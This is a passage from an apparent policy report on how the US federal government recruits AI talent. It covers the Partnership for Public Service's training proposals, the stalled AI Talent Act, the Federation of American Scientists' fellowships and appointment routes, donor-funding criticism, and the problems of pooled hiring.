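The Partnership's proposals only partly answered Ho. In its 2024 letter, it asked for standard job series in fields like AI, but as part of a complete overhaul of federal pay, which was unlikely to happen soon. In its 2025 comments, it more modestly suggested that the government "consider" AI-related classifications and that agencies decide in the meantime which existing series to use. Nothing like a forecast appeared until the two-year inventory of 2026, after the surge had ended.

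The surge did turn out to be brief, but that was because the new administration dismissed many of the recruits. Neither a forecast nor a job code would have protected people who were still on probation, though a common code might have made it possible to count how many stayed.

### Training for leaders

The Partnership argues that hiring specialists achieves little if the officials around them don't understand the technology. A data scientist may build a tool, but a chief information officer has to run it, a general counsel has to review its effects on privacy and a programme manager has to interpret its results. In its 2024 letter, the Partnership therefore recommended basic AI training for all employees and, for some, further training in procurement, risk, bias and privacy. It also asked for AI to be added to the Executive Core Qualifications, the standards for senior federal executives.

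The Partnership provides some of this training through its AI Center for Government, which serves federal, state and local officials. Officials in the centre's AI Government Leadership Program learn about AI strategy and exchange practices. According to the Partnership, it has "developed over a thousand government AI leaders" since 2018. That is about four times the number of AI specialists the surge had hired by November 2024, but the two figures measure different things. The training total covers several years and doesn't separate federal officials from others, and training an existing manager takes far less effort than appointing someone new.

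A head count also can't show whether the training worked. In the Partnership's 2018 report, Anastasoff and Smith advised the government to pay only for courses that change how people behave, and ideally to check whether the change improved results. They cited a 2012 Government Accountability Office survey in which only 8 of 27 agency HR chiefs said they had a formal process for evaluating the effect of training on their agency's goals, and another 11 said they sometimes did. In 2024 the Partnership applied the same standard to others' training when it urged Congress to evaluate the AI courses that a 2022 law had required for federal purchasing staff. To evaluate its own leadership programme in a comparable way, the Partnership would check whether graduates' agencies hired better specialists or dropped bad AI projects sooner.

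### The AI Talent Act

On 10 December 2025, members of both parties introduced a bill in the House and Senate that contains several of the Partnership's ideas. Sara Jacobs, a California Democrat, led the House version with Jay Obernolte, Shontel Brown and Pat Fallon. Andy Kim and Jon Husted introduced the Senate version.

The House text of the *AI Talent Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025) would let an agency create a talent team of recruiters, assessment specialists and technical experts. The team would help write job announcements, improve tests and share lists of qualified candidates. OPM could create a central team to lead pooled hiring. Experts could write a test with HR staff, then use it to decide who qualifies or to rank applicants. The tests could include coding exercises, structured interviews and assessments from industry.

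Most of these provisions are optional, and agencies could already do much of what they describe. The Digital Service had its own talent team a decade earlier, and the Competitive Service Act already lets agencies share candidate lists. The bill's two firmer requirements are that OPM run an online platform where agencies can share and adapt tests, and that, starting five years after the bill becomes law, agencies no longer rely solely or mainly on automated self-ratings to examine applicants. An agency's HR chief could waive the limit on self-ratings by sending OPM a written justification, but the waiver would take effect only once OPM had published it.

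The summary from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Reps. Jacobs, Obernolte, Fallon, Brown and Sens. Kim, Husted Lead Bipartisan* (2025), makes the bill sound stronger than it is. It describes a platform for "validated" tests, but under the bill OPM is not responsible for validating them, and users are left to rate their usefulness. The summary also says the bill would "phase out" automated self-assessments over five years, but the bill sets no intermediate steps, and agencies could still use self-ratings as a minor part of an examination after that.

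The bill would not create an AI job series or require a workforce forecast, so it addresses neither of Ho's complaints. It also provides no money, although the Partnership regards funding for tests and HR staff as essential. Jacobs's office listed endorsements from the advocacy group Encode AI and two think tanks, the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation and the Bipartisan Policy Center. The Partnership was not on the list, and it didn't mention the bill in its recommendations to Congress a month later.

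The bill appears to have stalled. In mid-2026 the tracker wtfvote.us' *AI Talent Act* still listed the referral to the oversight committee on the day of introduction as the latest House action, and another tracker, *S. 3410 (119th)*, showed the Senate version in committee too. In April 2026 Obernolte and Ted Lieu introduced a larger package that combined more than 20 bipartisan AI proposals, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Obernolte Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Advance American Leadership* (2026). That package, U.S. Congress' *American Leadership in AI Act* (2026), lists no section on talent teams in its table of contents, even though Obernolte sponsored both bills. If the AI Talent Act doesn't pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

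## What the Federation of American Scientists proposed on temporary appointments and shared hiring pools

The Partnership mainly wanted agencies to get better at describing their jobs and testing applicants for them. The Federation of American Scientists (FAS) focused on shortening the hiring process by borrowing experts for a year or two and letting many agencies hire from one list. Atomic researchers founded FAS in 1945 in response to the bomb, and it now works on science and technology policy more broadly. Some federal documents also use "FAS" for the unrelated Federal Acquisition Service, the GSA's purchasing arm.

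### Proposals before and after the AI order

FAS publishes policy memos through a programme called the Day One Project. Two years before the AI order, the Day One Project's *Technical Talent Strategies to Build Capacity, Accelerate Priorities, and Drive Change* (2021) set out targets for the Biden administration:

- fill more than 5,000 posts by the end of 2021, after updating each department's list of missing technical skills;
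- hire about 1,000 permanent staff through SME-QA in 2021;
- place at least 50 early-career technologists through the new US Digital Corps in the first half of fiscal 2022;
- create or expand a Schedule A fellowship at every cabinet-level agency.

These numbers were ambitious, given that the AI talent surge later brought in about 250 people in a year. FAS published the memo on 25 October 2021, when the first two deadlines were ten weeks away. The text was probably written months earlier, since it refers to a "recently released" budget that had come out in May. The memo mentions AI once, in a recommendation that agencies adopting it should have strong data leaders.

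FAS welcomed the AI order on the day Biden signed it. Its statement, *'Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI' is Necessary and Urgent* (2023), mentions the federal AI workforce only briefly and contains no hiring proposals. FAS said more about the order's visa provisions, which were meant to bring foreign AI specialists into the country. But federal agencies generally employ only US citizens, so easier visas would mainly help companies and universities.

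FAS argued for the visa changes in *Unlocking American Competitiveness*. It noted that 59% of top-tier AI researchers work in the United States, but only 20% took their first degree there. Letting students renew visas without leaving the country could help almost 450,000 people in science and engineering. FAS also wanted the Labor Department to update its list of occupations with too few American workers. The list had not changed since 1991, and employers recruiting for an occupation on it can skip a certification process that takes about 300 days. This list is also called Schedule A, but it is unrelated to the federal hiring authority of the same name. The order only told the department to ask the public for information about the list, and FAS acknowledged that the benefits depended on what agencies did next.

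### How the Talent Hub places a fellow

FAS itself also recruits experts for agencies through the Impact Fellowship, which its Talent Hub started in March 2021. The first fellow, John Whitmer, went to the Education Department's research institute, where he studied whether AI could score a national school exam, as FAS recounts in *I've always been around people who make a living by caring*.

In *People are Policy*, FAS outlines how an agency that lacks a particular skill submits a position to the Talent Hub and asks for a fellow whose costs FAS will cover fully or partly. According to the *Impact Fellowship FAQ* (2023), FAS then advertises the position, screens applications, interviews candidates by video and sends the agency a shortlist. The agency holds its own interviews and makes the final choice. Most fellows serve for one year, and some extend.

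FAS can recruit a fellow, but the agency still needs a lawful way to take that person on, such as an appointment under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA) of 1970. The Partnership for Public Service's *IPA Agency and Candidate Guidebook* (2024) explains that the act created an exchange of staff between the federal government and state and local governments. Universities, tribal governments, federally funded research centres and approved nonprofits can now take part too.

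The other way is Schedule A(r), a part of Schedule A reserved for fellowships and similar programmes. It is older than the Schedule A authority that OPM granted for the AI order. FAS compares the options in its 2023 guide for agencies, *Flexible Hiring Resources for Federal Managers*.

| | IPA detail | IPA temporary appointment | Schedule A(r) fellowship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fellow's status | Stays on the home organisation's staff | Becomes a temporary federal employee but keeps the home job | Becomes a temporary federal employee |
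| Who pays | Agency, home organisation or donor, as agreed | Agency, home organisation or donor, as agreed | The partner organisation, in FAS's model agreement |
| Longest term | Two years, plus two more by agreement | Two years, plus two more by agreement | Four years |
| Permanent job afterwards | Agencies should not offer one | Agencies should not offer one | No automatic conversion |

Details are much more common than temporary appointments. An agency can arrange either kind of IPA assignment at any time without OPM's approval. It signs an agreement with the home organisation that covers the fellow's duties, the division of costs and the applicable conflict-of-interest laws. The agency's HR office and lawyers usually review the agreement. A nonprofit must first get an agency to certify its eligibility, but other agencies can accept that certification.

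Companies can't lend staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA), so an engineer at a technology company needs an eligible organisation, such as FAS, to act as the home employer. However, FAS's guide says that an IPA candidate must have held a career position with the home organisation for at least 90 days, and that temporary staff don't qualify. The FAQ says that most fellows are independent contractors of FAS, placed through mechanisms "such as" the IPA. These statements are hard to reconcile, and neither document explains how a contractor meets the 90-day rule. Some fellows may enter through Schedule A(r) instead.

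FAS thinks agencies use the IPA far too little, because few have staff who know the rules and many good candidates have never heard of it. A GSA office that evaluates government programmes received more than 500 applications for five IPA positions in 2020, which is some evidence of unmet interest.

Either organisation or the fellow can end an IPA assignment at any time, ideally with 30 days' notice. FAS's model agreement for Schedule A(r) sets a notice period of seven days.

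### Who pays, and how many fellows served

More than 20 philanthropic donors fund the fellowships. Fellows who work as contractors get no employer benefits, so FAS adds $2,000 a month to their pay for health and living costs. A fully funded fellow is attractive to an agency with no money for another salary.

Private funding also led to the most serious criticism of the programme. In January 2023, Senator Grassley, an Iowa Republican, asked the White House science office for its records on FAS fellows (Grassley, 2023). He cited Politico reports that Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, had helped fund the salaries of more than two dozen Biden administration officials through FAS while investing in AI companies. Schmidt's philanthropic venture, Schmidt Futures, was an FAS donor. Grassley asked how the science office handled potential conflicts of interest, but he did not accuse any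 fellow of acting on Schmidt's behalf.

In its *Statement on Science Funding*, Schmidt Futures replied that the science office had long used outside fellows and that Congress had created the IPA for such "tours of duty", often at no cost to taxpayers. This is a good defence of the arrangement's legality, but it doesn't settle whether a donor could benefit from it. The federal ethics rules that fellows must follow mainly cover their own interests and those of their employers, not those of a donor who funds the employer.

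Having many donors limits each one's influence, and the agency chooses the fellow. However, Grassley quoted a 2021 White House email saying that the Energy Department had "secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for a particular person. So at least one official thought of a donor as paying for an individual fellow.

The number of fellows is uncertain. In its *FAS Annual Report 2023*, FAS says it placed 71 in fiscal 2023 and agreed to place 35 at the Department of Agriculture over five years. Its tax filing for the year to June 2023, excerpted in Impala's *Federation of American Scientists*, lists 50 placements. The filing may count only fellows in federal agencies, or only those serving at the time. FAS says the fellowship had placed "more than 100 technical experts" in total by June 2025.

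None of these figures shows how many fellows worked on AI, and FAS does not seem to have published that number. The two annual figures also cover a period that ended before the surge began. Even fellows who served during the surge might not be included in the government's hiring totals, because a fellow on an IPA detail is not a federal hire.

### A standing pool of vetted experts

In December 2024, FAS published a plan for a pool of scientists and engineers whom any agency could hire within days, whereas fellowships fill one position at a time. *Onboarding Critical Talent in Days* (Hartwig, 2024) proposed that a "STEM talent lead" in the White House science office run the pool. The president could create a new post for this role or promote either the coordinator of the AI and Tech Talent Task Force or the budget office's senior adviser on talent.

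The talent lead would identify the scarcest skills and recruit people who have them. Experts borrowed from several agencies would assess the candidates through SME-QA. Those who passed would go on a government-wide certificate, and any agency could then make them an offer. An agency with no machine learning engineers could hire its first one without judging the candidate's skills itself.

Little of this required new law. OPM had already approved SME-QA and shared certificates, and agencies were already identifying critical skills under the AI order. Hartwig wanted the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) to make sharing the default for critical, scientific and national security jobs. He also wanted to let employees with good reviews join the pool when they left government. They might keep their security clearances and return as occasional consultants, which existing rules allow. The reserve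 of outside AI experts that Trump ordered in June 2026 resembles this part of the plan, though there is no evidence that one led to the other.

The promise of hiring "in days" applies only to people already on the list. Hartwig acknowledged that a government-wide hiring action can take several months to set up and carry out, especially when it needs OPM's approval. After that, the agency still has to onboard the person, which only some agencies can do in days. Slow onboarding later held up the Tech Force too.

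The timing was also poor. Hartwig wanted the talent lead to draw on the US Digital Service and 18F, but within months Musk's team had absorbed the US Digital Service and the GSA had closed 18F.

### Where pooled hiring breaks down

Hartwig's plan depends on agencies hiring from a list someone else made. In *Successful Pooled Hiring Starts With Diving the Deep End*, which FAS published, a former OMB official who had promoted this method under Biden explained in 2026 why agencies often don't do this. The official is unusually candid about the mistakes OMB and OPM made.

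When agencies sign up and say they need people, OPM or a lead agency runs an expensive recruitment drive for them. By the time the certificate is ready, the agencies may have changed their plans or may be slow to make offers. Some candidates' eligibility expires before anyone contacts them. The former official would admit only agencies with funded vacancies, and would make any that then hired nobody explain why publicly to the President's Management Council, a group of senior agency managers.

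The next step is to prepare the job description and the test, which agencies should have ready before they advertise. OPM and the Permitting Council, which coordinates federal approval of large infrastructure projects, once ran a joint announcement for environmental protection specialists. There was no standard test for each grade, and writing the tests delayed the whole process.

Once the certificate exists, agencies often screen the candidates again, partly because OPM's guidance requires an agency using another agency's list to check that the original criteria suit its own job. Some agencies screened people two or three times, which took more work than running separate hiring actions would have. The former official thinks agencies would trust a list more if their own experts had helped design the assessment. That seems plausible, but it would take more expert time, which is already the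 main drawback of SME-QA.

Many managers never hear about the list. The government has more than 200,000 hiring managers, most of whom hire very few people. News of pooled hiring actions often gets no further than senior HR officials. The hiring software doesn't alert managers who start drafting a job announcement that a suitable list already exists. Even a manager who knows about a list may need a password and permission from several intermediaries to use it.

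OMB and OPM had tried to fix some of this in August 2024 with memo M-24-16. It told agencies to look for an existing certificate before starting a new hiring action, give managers better access to certificates, and maintain teams devoted to better hiring. It also called for a central library of job descriptions. The former official said agencies mostly did not check for existing certificates, and proposed building the check into the hiring software so that managers had to see any matching certificate before they could continue.

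The last problem is that agencies usually stop cooperating after the certificate is issued, and each holds its own interviews and makes offers at its own pace. The former official wants agencies to interview on the same days and make offers within 48 hours. For jobs that agencies always need to fill, such as IT managers, the list would stay open permanently.

Pooled hiring has worked in some cases. During the Biden administration's infrastructure drive, OPM worked with seven agencies that hired roughly 5,000 people, and the Department of Agriculture hired 39 HR specialists from one certificate. Those 39 hires exceeded the average OPM was aiming for. Its goal for fiscal 2024 and 2025, *Streamline the hiring experience through the use of pooled/shared hiring actions*, was 700 hires from 28 actions, or 25 each. At that rate, 5,000 hires would have needed 200 actions, so the infrastructure total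 probably includes many people whom agencies hired in other ways.

The AI talent surge's clearest test of pooled hiring was what OPM described as a "large-scale hiring action for data scientists" led by the AI and Tech Talent Task Force. OPM did not say how many people agencies hired through it. The former official lists certificates for data scientists among the successes of pooled hiring, but also gives no number.

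The former official credited the Tech Force with better marketing than earlier efforts, new partnerships with companies and close attention from OPM's director. But agencies still made their own selections and offers, and the official wondered whether they would hire at all. Agencies did hire, but by November 2026 the programme had reached only half its goal. The attention from OPM's leaders may also hide weaknesses in the method, which could reappear when those leaders move on.

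### The May 2025 hiring memos

The Trump administration adopted several ideas that FAS supported. On 29 May 2025, OPM issued the Merit Hiring Plan and a memo on senior executives. FAS and the Niskanen Center, a Washington think tank, reviewed both in *Breaking Down the New Memos on Federal Hiring*.

They praised the plan for directing agencies to share candidates and job descriptions, and for limiting self-ratings to checks of minimum qualifications. Agencies would also have to use a technical or other alternative assessment for every job. The plan limited résumés to two pages and set a target of 80 days for each hire. It also promised to complete a Biden-era proposal, the "rule of many", which lets an agency decide how many applicants to consider, such as the top 10% of scorers or the top 50 people.

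FAS and Niskanen objected most to the plan's political tests. The plan introduced essay questions for nearly all applicants, including one about which of the president's executive orders mattered to them. They called this a partisan loyalty test and pointed out that it was irrelevant to most jobs. Agency leaders or their delegates would also have to approve each position before advertising it and each selection before making an offer. These extra approvals would create a risk of political abuse and make the 80-day target harder to meet.

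They also doubted that OPM could carry out the plan. It came with no new money, OPM had lost nearly all of its data analytics team, and the White House had proposed cutting OPM's staff by more than a quarter. The two groups recalled that a Clinton-era effort to simplify hiring had failed because HR offices lacked resources.

In their 2025 review, FAS and Niskanen wrote of agencies' "recent tremendous success" with shared hiring. FAS has since become less enthusiastic. A year later, the former OMB official called the record of shared hiring "uneven" and described failures over several administrations.

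### Help for technologists leaving government

In 2025 FAS also responded to experienced technologists losing or leaving federal jobs. In March it announced a six-month senior fellowship whose first group included former federal officials. In June FAS and Georgetown University announced places for nine more former officials.

Two of the nine had worked on the AI order at the US Digital Service. Thushan Amarasiriwardena had led work on AI products for agencies such as the tax service, and Faith Savaiano had helped carry out the order's workforce provisions. Before joining the government, Savaiano had helped launch and run a fellowship programme at FAS, so at least one person in the surge already had experience of FAS's placements.

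FAS also supported a job board for a much larger group, former federal scientists and engineers. It listed vacancies at regional technology centres that receive federal support. The organisers cited a survey of federal workers in which 53% already lived outside the Washington area and 54% were willing to move. They called the board an experiment, and there are no public figures on how many people found work through it.

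Like the Tech Talent Project, FAS has since shifted some of its work to the states. In 2026 it advertised for an AI/ML Engineering Director Fellow to help build a state government's first AI laboratory. The fellow would be a full-time FAS employee for two years, with a salary of $164,000. Most of FAS's earlier federal fellows had been contractors on one-year terms.
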